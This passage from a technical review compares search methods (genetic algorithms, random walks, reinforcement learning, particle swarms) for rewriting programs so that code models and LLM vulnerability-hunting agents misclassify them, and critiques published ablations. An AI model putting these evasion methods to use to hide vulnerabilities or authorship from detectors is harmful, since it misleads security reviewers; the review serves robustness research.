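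The disguises seem to have transferred better than the imitations, but the models tended to answer "different" in general, which makes disguises look more effective and imitations less so. The search had also optimised these programs against other classifiers, so a search that used GPT-4o's own answers could have found more damaging programs.

*AdverMCTS* (2026) also uses tree search around code models, but to find test inputs rather than rewrites. One component writes candidate programs, and another searches for inputs on which they disagree, since a disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. The search keeps its tree as new candidates arrive, so later searches benefit from earlier ones. Keeping the tree would also work in a search over rewrites. Quiring and colleagues start a new tree for every file, even though a rewrite that works on one of a programmer's files may well work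 on the next.

Cost is a bigger problem when the victim model is an agent. With Ling and colleagues' default of up to 240 simulations per program, a tree search could cost up to $480 at two dollars per run. Fixed rewrites don't need a search, and Zhu and colleagues found that even a budget of eight dollars per run didn't restore GPT-5.6 Sol's original success rate.

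## Genetic, Markov chain and reinforcement-learning search compared

Greedy search and tree search build a chain one rewrite at a time. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a collection of complete candidates and combines the promising ones. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes such methods as a flexible framework for attacks when the search space is discrete or constrained, or when the attacker can only query the model. Attacks that rewrite programs often meet all three conditions.

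### Breeding sets of rewrites

The vocabulary comes from biology. The *population* is the current collection of candidates, and *fitness* is the number that ranks them, for example how far each one lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct answer. Each round works as follows:

1. **Evaluation.** Compute the fitness of every candidate.
2. **Selection.** Choose parents at random, favouring the fitter candidates.
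3. **Crossover.** Make a child by taking some parts from one parent and the rest from another.
4. **Mutation.** Make a small random change to some of the children.
5. **Replacement.** Let the children replace the old population. Many versions also copy the best few candidates over unchanged, which is known as *elitism*.

CloneGen's strings of bits, with a 1 for every site that the tool changes, suit this procedure well. For `countAbove`, four bits could stand for converting the loop, inverting the condition, swapping `count` and `n`, and inserting `spare`, in that order. With the invented scores from the tree search example, a starting population might look like this:

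| String | Rewrites | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Convert, invert | 0.55 |
| 0011 | Swap, insert | 0.84 |
| 0010 | Swap | 0.86 |
| 1001 | Convert, insert | 0.88 |

Selection favours the first two strings. If crossover cuts both in the middle and swaps their second halves, the children are 1111 and 0000. The second is the original program, but the first lowers the model's confidence to 0.49 and changes its answer.

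A cut after the first bit would have been much less useful because it separates the loop conversion from the inversion, and neither has any effect alone. The resulting strings, 1011 and 0100, score 0.84 and 0.90. The chance that crossover keeps a useful pair together therefore depends on how far apart the two bits are. A 45-bit string has 44 places to cut, so a single random cut separates two neighbouring bits once in 44 times and always separates the first from the last. An attacker could put sites that are close together in the program next to each other in the string, but this only helps if nearby rewrites are the ones that work together.

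Random strings are also surprisingly good at finding rewrites that work only in pairs. If every bit starts as a random 0 or 1, a quarter of the strings contain any given pair, and a population of 20 contains it at least once 99.7% of the time. A random chain of five from a catalogue of 36 contained a given pair only 1.4% of the time. But a random 45-bit string applies about 22 or 23 rewrites to a program that fits on half a page. An attacker who wants small edits has to start with mostly zeros, which gives up much of the advantage, or subtract from the fitness for every rewrite.

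### When crossover breaks a program

Every bit string describes a set of changes to the same original program. The child of two valid strings is therefore also valid, as long as the tool can apply its rewrites in any combination.

Cutting and joining source text offers no such guarantee. Suppose one parent is the original `countAbove` and the other is the version with a while-loop. A child could take the loop's header from the first and its body from the second:

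```java
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > t) {
            count++;
        }
        i++;
    }
```

This compiles, but `i` now goes up twice per pass, so the function checks only every other element. Other splices don't compile, for example when one half declares `size` and the other returns `count`.

Crossing over two chains is less risky. A child might inherit the swap of `n` and `i` without the loop conversion that makes it possible. If the tool skips rewrites that don't apply, the program stays correct and the chain is shorter than intended. Lists of new variable names can also be recombined safely, as long as no two variables end up with the same name. ALERT, from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), runs a genetic search over such lists when its greedy search fails.

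### Random walks and learned policies

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* keeps only one candidate. At each step it proposes a random change, such as applying or undoing a rewrite, and decides whether to accept it. In the simplest version, the Metropolis rule, it always accepts a change that lowers the score or leaves it the same. It accepts a change that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

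where $T$ is a *temperature* that the attacker sets. At $T = 0.05$, the search accepts a rise from 0.55 to 0.60 about 37% of the time and a rise from 0.55 to 0.75 about 2% of the time.

This rule can get past the flat stretches that stop a greedy search. In `countAbove`, the random walk accepts the loop conversion even though the confidence stays at 0.90, and may then propose the inversion, which lowers the confidence to 0.55. But the walk wanders a lot. On a flat stretch, it is as likely to undo a useful rewrite as to keep it, and it doesn't record which programs it has visited. MHM, a 2020 attack that only renames variables, uses this type of search.

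In *reinforcement learning*, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses, to earn more reward. Here the actions are rewrites. Unlike the other methods, reinforcement learning produces a policy that can carry over from one program to the next. If splitting declarations usually works against a given detector, a trained policy can try that first, while a genetic algorithm or a random walk has to rediscover it for every program. However, the attacker must train the policy first.

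### Four strategies, one set of rewrites

Zhang and colleagues ran random search and all three of these methods in CloneGen with the same 15 rewrites, so the searches can be compared on their own. Most studies that compare attacks change both the rewrites and the search. The table shows each strategy's objective and how long it took to generate variants of 52,000 programs.

| Strategy | Objective | Uses a detector? | Total time | Time per program |
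|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No | 0.88 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| Genetic | Distance from the original text | No | 4.33 hours | 0.30 seconds |
| Markov chain | Perplexity | No | 20.70 hours | 1.43 seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Verdict of a substitute detector | Yes | 168 hours | 11.6 seconds |

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so unusual code has a high perplexity. The substitute detector is TextLSTM, a recurrent network. The learner's reward depends on whether TextLSTM still classifies the rewritten program as a clone of the original.

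Zhang and colleagues then measured how many of the rewritten clones three detectors missed, and found reinforcement learning the most effective strategy overall. However, as the third column of the table shows, the learner was the only one of the four to receive any feedback from a detector. The genetic algorithm and the random walk searched for programs that differ from the original or have a particular perplexity, which is not the same as fooling a detector. The learner's advantage may therefore come from its objective rather than its search method.

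Textual distance from the original program is an especially weak guide to whether a rewrite will fool the detector. Adding junk code increases the distance even if the detector ignores junk code. A rewrite that changes few characters but much of the syntax tree would get a low fitness score and probably be discarded.

The learner had trained on TextLSTM, which was also one of the three detectors under attack, while the other strategies had no prior exposure to it. The two remaining detectors are a fairer test because the learner's rewrites had to transfer to models it hadn't trained on. On one of them, TBCCD, the genetic algorithm did better than the learner. TBCCD works on syntax trees, so a policy trained to fool a model that reads code as text may transfer poorly to it.

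With little extra work, the comparison could have separated the effect of the search method from the effect of the information available to it. It could have used TextLSTM's output as the genetic algorithm's fitness, or given random search as much time as the learner. In the 11.6 seconds that the learner needed per program, random search could generate about 190 variants, and the attacker could keep one that TextLSTM fails to recognise. If one random variant in 50 fools TextLSTM, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 190 does. Running TextLSTM on all of them would add some time, but the learner had to run it too.

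The experiment can show at most that reinforcement learning with feedback from a detector usually beats search without feedback, and it can't rank the search methods. Reinforcement learning also used about 190 times the resources of random search and 39 times those of the genetic algorithm.

### Guidance that didn't help

Feedback from a model helps a search only if it measures the right thing. *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (Vahdat Pour, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared an evolutionary search with random rewriting and found little benefit from the evolutionary search, even though it used feedback from neural networks.

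The researchers used ten kinds of rewrite for Java. Four rename variables, parameters, methods or API calls, using synonyms. The rest add a variable, a parameter or a print statement, convert loops, replace conditions with equivalent ones, or change what a method returns. The search works directly on source code, so they left out crossover, expecting it to produce many programs that don't compile. In each round, the search copies the fittest programs unchanged and applies random rewrites to some of the others.

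One baseline applies one randomly chosen rewrite to each program and the other applies five, both without looking at any model. The researchers took the number five from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The table shows how much each method lowered the models' scores, as a percentage of the original score.

| Model and task | One random rewrite | Five random rewrites | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
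| code2vec, method naming | 3.3% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| code2seq, method naming | 4.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| code2seq, summarisation | 17.1% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| CodeBERT, code search | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| CodeBERT, documentation | 21.5% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| **Median** | 4.52% | 5.97% | 5.24% |
| **Mean** | 9.58% | 8.01% | 5.41% |

The guided search did the least damage on four of the five tasks and had the lowest mean of the three methods, so Vahdat Pour and colleagues overrate it when they conclude from the similar medians that all three are equally effective. It also took about ten hours per model, twice as long as the baselines by the researchers' estimate. With only five tasks, they could not run a meaningful significance test.

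The table also gives evidence against the idea that longer chains do more harm, since one random rewrite did more damage than five on two of the five tasks. The researchers treat the large drops for single rewrites as outliers and don't explain them further.

The fitness function may be why the guidance failed. The researchers make many slightly altered copies of the victim model, for example by adding noise to its weights, and run each candidate program through all of them. If $m$ is the original model and $M$ is the set of altered copies, the fitness of a program $t$ is

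$$\frac{|\{m' \in M : m'(t) \neq m(t)\}|}{|M|},$$

which is the share of copies that disagree with the original model.

Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a program lies close to the boundary between two answers, where a small change could alter the result. But the fitness formula doesn't use the correct answer. Suppose the victim model barely predicts the right name for one rewritten program, and 40 of 100 copies disagree with it. For a second program, it predicts a wrong name with high confidence, and only two copies disagree. The attacker wants the second program, but the first has a fitness of 0.40 and the second only 0.02. The search would keep the program that failed to fool the model and might well rewrite the one that succeeded, a bias that random rewriting doesn't have.

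The way the researchers altered the models could also be a problem. Seven of their nine kinds of alteration change the internal state or gates of a recurrent network, and only one of the three models, code2seq, has such a network. The guided search came first only on code2seq, but it came last on that model's other task, so the choice of alterations can't fully explain the results.

A search like this may still be good at finding borderline programs, which could explain why its output was the most useful of the three for retraining the models.

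### A swarm that alternates between names and structure

*HogVul* guides its search by the model's confidence in the correct label, the most direct feedback available to an attacker without access to the model's internals. It uses *particle swarm optimisation*, in which a group of candidates, called particles, move through the search space and share their best find. HogVul uses 20 particles, each a complete set of renamings for the program, and runs for up to 20 rounds.

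Three things determine how a particle moves: its previous direction, the best position it has found itself, and the best position that any particle has found. In symbols, a particle at position $X_t$ with velocity $V_t$ gets the new velocity

$$V_{t+1} = \omega V_t + C_1 (G_{\text{local}} - X_t) + C_2 (G_{\text{global}} - X_t),$$

where $G_{\text{local}}$ and $G_{\text{global}}$ are the two best positions. Over the course of the search, $C_1$ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 and $C_2$ rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so particles first rely on their own experience and later gather around the swarm's best result.

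A variable's name can't move 30% of the way from `count` to `size`, so HogVul turns each variable's velocity $v$ into a probability of changing its name, $1/(1+e^{-v})$. A velocity of 0 gives a 50% chance and a velocity of 2 gives 88%.

If the confidence stops falling for a couple of rounds, HogVul switches from renaming to control-flow rewrites, such as converting loops or replacing a switch statement with a series of if-statements. It applies these to the best program found so far and can later switch back in the same way. Strike finishes all its structural rewrites before it renames anything.

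The main experiment covers three victim models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) on three datasets of C and C++ functions. The baselines are ALERT, which only renames, and DIP, which inserts dead code. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 79.6% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| DiverseVul | 50.3% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
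| BigVul | 53.4% | 65.3% | 83.4% |
| **All** | 61.1% | 62.2% | 87.5% |

HogVul had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When each method was limited to 30,000 queries in total on Devign, HogVul attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88.2% of them, DIP attacked 135 and succeeded on 70.7%, and ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66.1%.

How much of this is due to the swarm is another matter. The two baselines each use one kind of edit and HogVul uses two, so it would probably have some advantage with any reasonable search. The budget test even suggests that the swarm has little time to do its work. It implies an average of 69 queries per program, which is fewer than four rounds for a swarm of 20, even if every query went to the swarm. Many attacks must therefore succeed while the particles are still close to their starting positions. (The paper also gives an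 average of 124 queries per successful attack, but at that rate the successes alone would have used about 47,700 of the 30,000 queries.)

The paper compares particle swarm optimisation with genetic, greedy and Markov chain search, but only through plots of where each method searched and how varied its final population was. The swarm's candidates ended up closest together, which the paper presents as a sign of good convergence. But a search can also converge on a bad solution, and designers of genetic algorithms usually try to avoid low diversity. The plots would be more informative alongside each method's success rate with the same edits and number of queries.

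Stronger baselines also narrow the gap. On Devign, SLODA, an attack that works on whole statements, fooled CodeBERT on 91.5% of programs, compared with 87.8% for HogVul in the same test. Against CodeT5, HogVul reached 97.3% and ITGen 96.3%. ITGen only renames, but Duan and colleagues describe its search as Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict which candidate to try next. The ITGen figure comes from ITGen's own paper, so the conditions may differ, but it suggests that a careful search over names alone can come close to HogVul's swarm search, which also rewrites control flow.

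### Evolution against language-model agents

The models discussed so far are small and answer in a fraction of a second. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary search to current agents. As in Zhu and colleagues' study, the defender does the rewriting. Developers often have to release JavaScript as readable source code, and the paper's tool, AntiAgent, rewrites it to make an attacker's agent less likely to find a vulnerability.

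The search has no crossover. In each round, a language model rewrites one program from the collection, and the tool discards the result if the known vulnerability no longer works. A detection agent then examines each surviving version three times. The search usually picks its next parent from the versions that hindered the agent most, but sometimes picks one that introduced a new kind of change. If it never did this, it would tend to accumulate the same few kinds of change, which an agent could learn to recognise.

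A single change rarely makes a capable agent miss a vulnerability altogether, so a yes-or-no score would give almost every candidate zero. Tian and colleagues therefore use a graded score. A candidate earns partial credit if the agent reports the vulnerability but gets the path of the data wrong, names the wrong type of flaw, or takes longer than before. The path has the largest weight, and the tool checks it by running the program and recording where the data went rather than relying on the agent's account.

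This keeps the score from being flat, as confidence values already do in attacks on classifiers. The score also avoids the mistake in Vahdat Pour and colleagues' fitness function, because it compares the agent's answer with the truth and is highest when a run misses the vulnerability.

The search ran for 300 rounds on each of 40 small programs. Searching and turning the results into reusable rules took about 433 hours and cost $731, or roughly six cents per round. That is far below the two dollars per run in Zhu and colleagues' study, mainly because the programs were short and the agent used an inexpensive model, GLM-5.3. The rules then apply to new programs without another search, much as a trained policy would. On 40 larger applications, four agents found 52% to 61% fewer known vulnerabilities once the rules had rewritten the code. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found all 40 in the original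 code and 45% of them after the rewriting.

Tian and colleagues also ran a test missing from CloneGen, changing only the information and keeping the search effort the same. They repeated the search in three versions on ten programs, with 100 rounds each.

| Version of the search | Usable rules | Reduction in vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14 | 28% |
| Without records of how the agent examined the code | 3 | 12% |
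| Without guidance on which kinds of change to try | 4 | 12% |

The tool also renames variables and functions. Renaming alone gives a reduction of 12%, so the rules from the two reduced searches added nothing. This is better evidence for the value of information than anything in the 2021 comparisons, but the numbers are small. Codex, the agent in this test, found 25 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the original code, so reductions of 28% and 12% correspond to seven and three hidden vulnerabilities. The argument for grading is plausible but still lacks a direct test, because neither of the reduced searches replaced the graded score with a simple yes or no.

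## Does structural rewriting find errors that renaming misses?

Strike and HogVul both beat attacks that only rename, and Duan and colleagues attribute much of Strike's lead to structural rewrites. But the claim that structural rewriting finds errors that renaming misses can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Structural rewrites can fool a model on their own | An attack that leaves all names alone and adds no new ones |
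| Adding structural rewrites to renaming raises the success rate | The same attack with and without them, given the same number of queries |
| Structural rewrites succeed on programs where a thorough renaming search fails | Results for each program, and a renaming search that had every chance to succeed |

Overall success rates are not enough to test the last claim. Suppose renaming fools a model on 60 of 100 programs and structural rewrites fool it on 30. Those 30 programs could all be among the 60, in which case structural rewriting found no new errors, or they could all be outside the 60.

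### When has a renaming search failed?

The usual renaming baseline is ALERT, from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. It hides a variable's name, uses CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT to generate replacements that fit the context, and keeps the 30 closest to the original. A greedy search then renames the variables one by one, starting with those that most affect the victim model's confidence. If that fails, a genetic search recombines the renamings.

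The paper also compares three searches that choose from the same pool of names. The random walk is an adapted version of MHM.

| Victim model and task | Random walk | Greedy | Greedy, then genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 35.7% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.1% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT, authorship attribution | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 55.2% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
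| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship attribution | 32.1% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

In the last row, about 15% of the programs would have looked immune to renaming if the search had stopped after the greedy stage. ALERT isn't exhaustive either, because it renames only local variables and considers only names that a programmer might plausibly choose. A less natural name could still fool the model on a program where ALERT finds no error.

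### Strike without some of its stages

Duan and colleagues ran Strike with some of its rewrites switched off. The success rates below are averages over clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| Without dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| Without control-structure replacement | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
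| Without statement reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
| Without any structural rewrites | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
| Without renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Structural rewrites add 12.6 to 16.4 percentage points to what renaming achieves alone, less than the 27.2 to 48.1 points that renaming adds to structural rewrites.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because removing a stage also removes its queries, and Duan and colleagues don't give query counts for these versions. The version without renaming is probably at the greatest disadvantage, because Strike seems to use most of its queries for renaming. The 29% to 38% in the last row therefore probably understates what a longer structural search could achieve.

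The version without structural rewrites uses far fewer queries, but extra queries might not have helped it much. When Duan and colleagues varied the number of candidate names per variable from 10 to 50 and drew the names from up to four times as many programs, the success rate levelled off around the default settings. They tested this only on the full attack, on clone detection with CodeBERT, but the result makes it less likely that structural rewrites help only by adding queries.

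The choice of renaming search matters about as much as the structural rewrites do. On CodeGPT, ALERT's success rate averages 38.3% over the same three tasks. Strike's renaming stage alone reaches 53.2%, and adding structural rewrites raises this to 65.9%. Switching from ALERT's renaming search to Strike's therefore added 14.9 points, and the structural rewrites added 12.6. One likely reason for the first gain is that Strike also renames functions.

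A third of each average comes from vulnerability detection, where the detectors' low accuracy makes success rates hard to interpret. Duan and colleagues say that these programs come from Juliet, but the sizes of their training, validation and test sets and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% are the same as in ALERT's paper, which used Devign. The two papers may therefore have used the same data. A separate ablation for clone detection, where the models are far more accurate, would be much more convincing.

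### What the ablation shows about individual programs

Duan and colleagues report only success rates, though they must have had results for each program, because they used them in significance tests comparing their attack with others. The success rates still set some limits on how much the attacks' successes overlap.

If the full attack fools CodeBERT on 77 of 100 programs and the version without structural rewrites fools it on 63, the full attack succeeds on at least 14 programs where this renaming search fails. That is evidence for the third claim, although a more thorough renaming search might have succeeded on some of the 14. A good control would be to run the renaming search twice with different samples of names and count the programs on which only the second run succeeds.

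Structural rewrites alone fool the model on 29 of the 100 programs, but all 29 could be among the 63 where renaming succeeds. The 14 extra programs might all need both structural rewrites and new names. The figures therefore don't show that structural rewrites alone fool the model on any program that renaming misses.

The ablation also provides weak evidence that chains matter. Removing the dead-code, control-structure replacement and reordering rewrites one at a time weakens the attack on CodeBERT by 9.9, 7.2 and 5.6 points, or 22.7 in total, but removing all three together weakens it by only 13.9. The pattern is the same for CodeGPT (17.0 points against 12.6) and CodeT5 (23.0 against 16.4). The simplest explanation is that some programs need two or more kinds of structural rewrite, so the total counts them once for each kind they need. Some of the difference could also come from the greedy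 search taking a worse path when a stage is missing.

### Borrowing structure and names from other programs

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, ran a similar ablation on an attack called CODA. CODA finds the class the victim model ranks second most likely and makes the program look more like training examples from that class. If those examples mostly use while-loops, for instance, CODA will probably convert the program's for-loops to while-loops. It makes 64 structural variants, keeps the one most similar to the examples, and then replaces its variable names with names from the examples, one at a time.

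| Version of CODA | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| Without structural rewrites | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Without renaming | 35.1% | 26.2% |

These averages cover five classification tasks, and structural rewrites add 10 to 11 points, slightly less than in Strike. But the budgets are even less equal, because the renaming stage checks for success after every new name, while the version without renaming checks only the one variant that CODA keeps. Fooling CodeBERT on 35% of programs with a single attempt each is impressive, and running the model on all 64 variants would have tested structural rewriting more fairly.

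Even this version can add names, because one of its four groups of rewrites moves a constant into a new variable. Tian, Chen and Jin suggest that structural rewrites contribute less than renaming because they don't apply to every program, whereas nearly every program has something to rename.

### Two programs that renaming attacks failed to change

Both papers show a program on which earlier attacks failed. Strike's example is number 519 in its clone detection test set. A structural rewrite that inserted a few lines of dead code fooled the model after 152 queries. Four other attacks, including three that only rename (ALERT, BeamAttack and ITGen), failed after between 674 and 2,783 queries.

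This example is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The other attacks ran with their default settings and stopped by their own rules, so they may have stopped before running out of names to try. The fourth attack, CODA, does rewrite structure, so having structural rewrites available was not enough. Duan and colleagues also chose the example to illustrate Strike's strengths, so it can't show how common such programs are.

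CODA's example is a sorting function that the victim model classified correctly with 96.5% confidence. ALERT failed to fool the model on this function, and so did CARROT, which renames and inserts dead code. CODA converted two for-loops to while-loops and renamed `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`, copying both changes from a function that checks for palindromes. The model then predicted "palindrome" with 90.9% confidence. Because the attack changed loops and names together, the example doesn't show whether the loop changes mattered. Running the model once on the program with only the names changed would have tested this.

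### Structure or inserted words?

Some structural rewrites add words to a program, and a model might react to the words instead of the structure. Yefet and colleagues' unused variable `upperhexdigits` is an extreme case. We can test this possibility with results from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who measured each of their rewrites separately, both with names filled in at random and with names chosen by gradient. The table shows how many F1 points the models lost under each rewrite on java-small.

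| Rewrite | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the body in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Unroll a while-loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
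| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The three rewrites that lowered seq2seq's score most are all structural, but they aren't clear evidence that structural rewriting beats renaming, because much of the drop came from word choice. Adding a try/catch lowered the score by 2.5 points when the caught exception had a random name and by 9.4 when the name was chosen using the gradient. The structure was the same both times, so the choice of name accounts for nearly three-quarters of the larger drop. For dead code and print statements, the share was about half.

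Even the damage with random names isn't purely structural, because a random name is still a new word, and a print statement also adds `System.out.println`. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the strength of these rewrites to new tokens that confuse the model. Testing on method naming may also exaggerate the effect, since the model has to output words and tends to draw them from the code.

Unrolling a loop repeats code that is already there, and on its own it did not lower seq2seq's score. This is consistent with the idea that only the words matter, but it is weak evidence because unrolling requires a while-loop, whereas a print statement can be added to any method. The drop in score is averaged over all test methods, so if only a few of them contain a while-loop, even a large effect on those few would barely change the average.

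Strike's ablation suggests that inserted words don't explain the whole effect of structural rewriting. Statement reordering leaves every original statement unchanged and adds nothing, yet removing it lowers Strike's results by an average of 6.1 points over the three models. Removing dead-code insertion lowers them by 7.0. If only the inserted words mattered, the gap should be much larger. Reordering could still help indirectly, by giving the greedy renaming search a different program to start from.

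So this interpretation is largely right for Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method-naming models, but it can't explain all structural attacks. Quiring and colleagues' attack on authorship attribution has the same problem, since names, includes and type definitions contributed a large share of the effect.

### Structural rewrites against graph-based detectors

Rath and colleagues provide the best evidence that structural rewrites can work without new names. Their attack, NatGVD, never renames anything, and only one rewrite in the table, assignment splitting, adds names, such as `temp_0`. The table shows the evasion rates for some of the rewrites when applied at a single site, and then the rate for everything they tried, including pairs of different rewrites.

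| Rewrite | Devign | ReVeal | ReGVD | UniXcoder | LineVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition inversion | 16.6% | 49.2% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| For-loop to while-loop | 17.5% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapping the sides of a comparison | 1.9% | 46.6% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Assignment splitting | 2.7% | 28.1% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything | 33.3% | 53.0% | 36.0% | 13.5% | 2.1% |

The first three detectors are graph neural networks. Devign is the name of both a detector and a dataset. The rates for individual rewrites seem to count only functions where the rewrite can be applied, since some of these rates are higher than the detector's overall rate for single rewrites.

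Condition inversion only adds a "not" and rearranges the code, but it fooled all five detectors at least occasionally. Assignment splitting, the rewrite that adds names, was among the weakest. If the added words were what fooled the detectors, one would expect the opposite.

ReVeal may simply be unstable, since it missed 42% of vulnerabilities after a change as small as turning `k += 3` into `k = k + 3`. The results for Devign and ReGVD are more informative because only some of the rewrites fooled them.

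These rates also depend on many attempts. For UniXcoder, the tool generated 28,828 variants of 178 vulnerable functions, or about 162 each, and the 13.5% rate corresponds to 24 of those functions. Rath and colleagues say that their rewrites apply to between 31% and 63% of the correctly flagged functions, depending on the detector, which limits what any search over these rewrites can achieve.

The study supports the claim that structural rewrites work on their own, but it can't show that they beat renaming, because Rath and colleagues didn't run a renaming attack on these detectors. Instead, they measured how much each attack changes the program's graph. NatGVD changed the average number of connections per node by 10.9%, while ALERT and two other renaming attacks changed it by at most 0.004%. But the nodes also contain code, including names. Devign and ReVeal use word2vec to turn the text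 at each node into vectors of numbers, so new names change the model's input even when the graph's shape stays the same.

### Does the answer depend on how the model sees code?

Structural rewriting probably finds at least some errors that renaming misses. LineVul, a CodeBERT-based detector that takes only tokens as input, missed just 2.1% of vulnerabilities after Rath and colleagues' rewrites. ALERT's renamings fooled another CodeBERT-based vulnerability detector 53.6% of the time. The datasets differ and ALERT had access to confidence scores, so the gap may be smaller in a fair comparison. Even so, it suggests that detectors that process code as text depend heavily on names.

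*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) tested how well language models summarise code after all function names and internal variable names are replaced with random ones. Another language model scored the summaries. Renaming lowered the score of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2% when it saw only the text, and the score of a model of that size by 0.3% when it also received a graph of the code. With the graph, the model apparently needed the names much less.

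GraphCodeBERT only partly fits this pattern. Besides tokens, it is given which variables get their values from which others. It was more vulnerable than CodeBERT to ALERT's renamings on vulnerability detection (77.0% against 53.6%) but less vulnerable on clone detection (8.0% against 27.8%). CODA's structural rewrites alone fooled it less often than they fooled CodeBERT, perhaps because converting a loop hardly changes where values come from. Whether a model uses a graph therefore matters less than whether a particular rewrite changes the information in that graph.

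### Language models since 2025

Recent tests of language models often apply renaming and structural rewrites separately, using fixed or random changes without searching for the worst one. These tests are therefore mainly evidence about the effect of each kind of change alone.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs. In one version, they changed the programs' structure, including by converting loops and adding dead code. In another, they replaced the names in each program with common but unrelated ones from popular Python projects.

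| Model | Original | Structural rewrites | Renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | about 76.4% | about 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled, 8B | 67.8% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that structural rewrites harmed more than renaming did, and the difference is small. GPT-5.2's large drops may have little to do with either kind of change. In a separate test, Spiess and colleagues changed only the program's input, not its code, and GPT-5.2's accuracy still fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. If any departure from the original benchmark lowers accuracy by about 20 points, the model may have partly memorised the benchmark.

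Renaming local variables did the most damage in *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark that tests automated bug fixing, including by older models such as CodeT5. It lowered the share of bugs fixed within ten attempts by 50.5% to 57.3%. Loop conversion caused moderate drops, and adding a log statement caused smaller ones. Renaming parameters did much less harm than renaming local variables, even though both used the same method for choosing names, so how renaming compares with structural rewriting depends partly on which names are changed.

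Honarvar and colleagues' agents showed the reverse, since useless loops did them far more harm than renaming alone.

Zhu and colleagues compared two groups of rewrites on agents that look for vulnerabilities. The "natural" group consists of 21 changes that developers make, such as moving repeated code into a helper function. The "synthetic" group consists of renaming, removing comments, reformatting, adding dead code, turning if-statements into switch-statements and turning loops into recursion. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 63.3% to an average of 36.8% under natural rewrites and 45.0% under synthetic ones. But half of the synthetic group is structural too, so these averages don't show whether structural rewriting lowers success more than renaming does.

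A larger gap between the two groups appears when the agent knows how the code has changed. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol which rewrite they had applied and let it rewrite the code. Its success rate recovered by 25.9 points on synthetic rewrites but only 3.5 on natural ones. (The test probably used only some of the synthetic rewrites, because adding 25.9 points to their average of 45.0% would give a higher rate than on the original code.) An agent can give variables sensible names again without knowing the old ones, but undoing a new helper function is harder because the agent first has to find it among the many functions in the codebase.

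## Checking that the rewritten programs still do the same thing

An attack exposes an error only if the correct answer stays the same after the rewrite. Suppose a model flags a C function that copies too many bytes into a buffer, and a faulty rewrite shortens the copy so that it fits. If the model then answers "not vulnerable", it is right, but the attack still counts as a success. In authorship attribution, a change in behaviour doesn't alter the correct answer, but a programmer who wants to publish the disguised program still needs it to work.

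Mahmud and colleagues require that, on every possible input, the original and rewritten programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both stop or both run forever.

No algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two do the same thing. Suppose one program returns 1 immediately, and another silently runs an arbitrary program Q and then returns 1. The two are equivalent exactly when Q stops, so a general equivalence checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. A particular rewrite can still be proved safe under certain *side conditions*, which are facts about the program that must hold before a tool applies the rewrite. Quiring and colleagues therefore try to ensure equivalence when they design each rewrite, instead of comparing programs afterwards.

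### A loop conversion that can run forever

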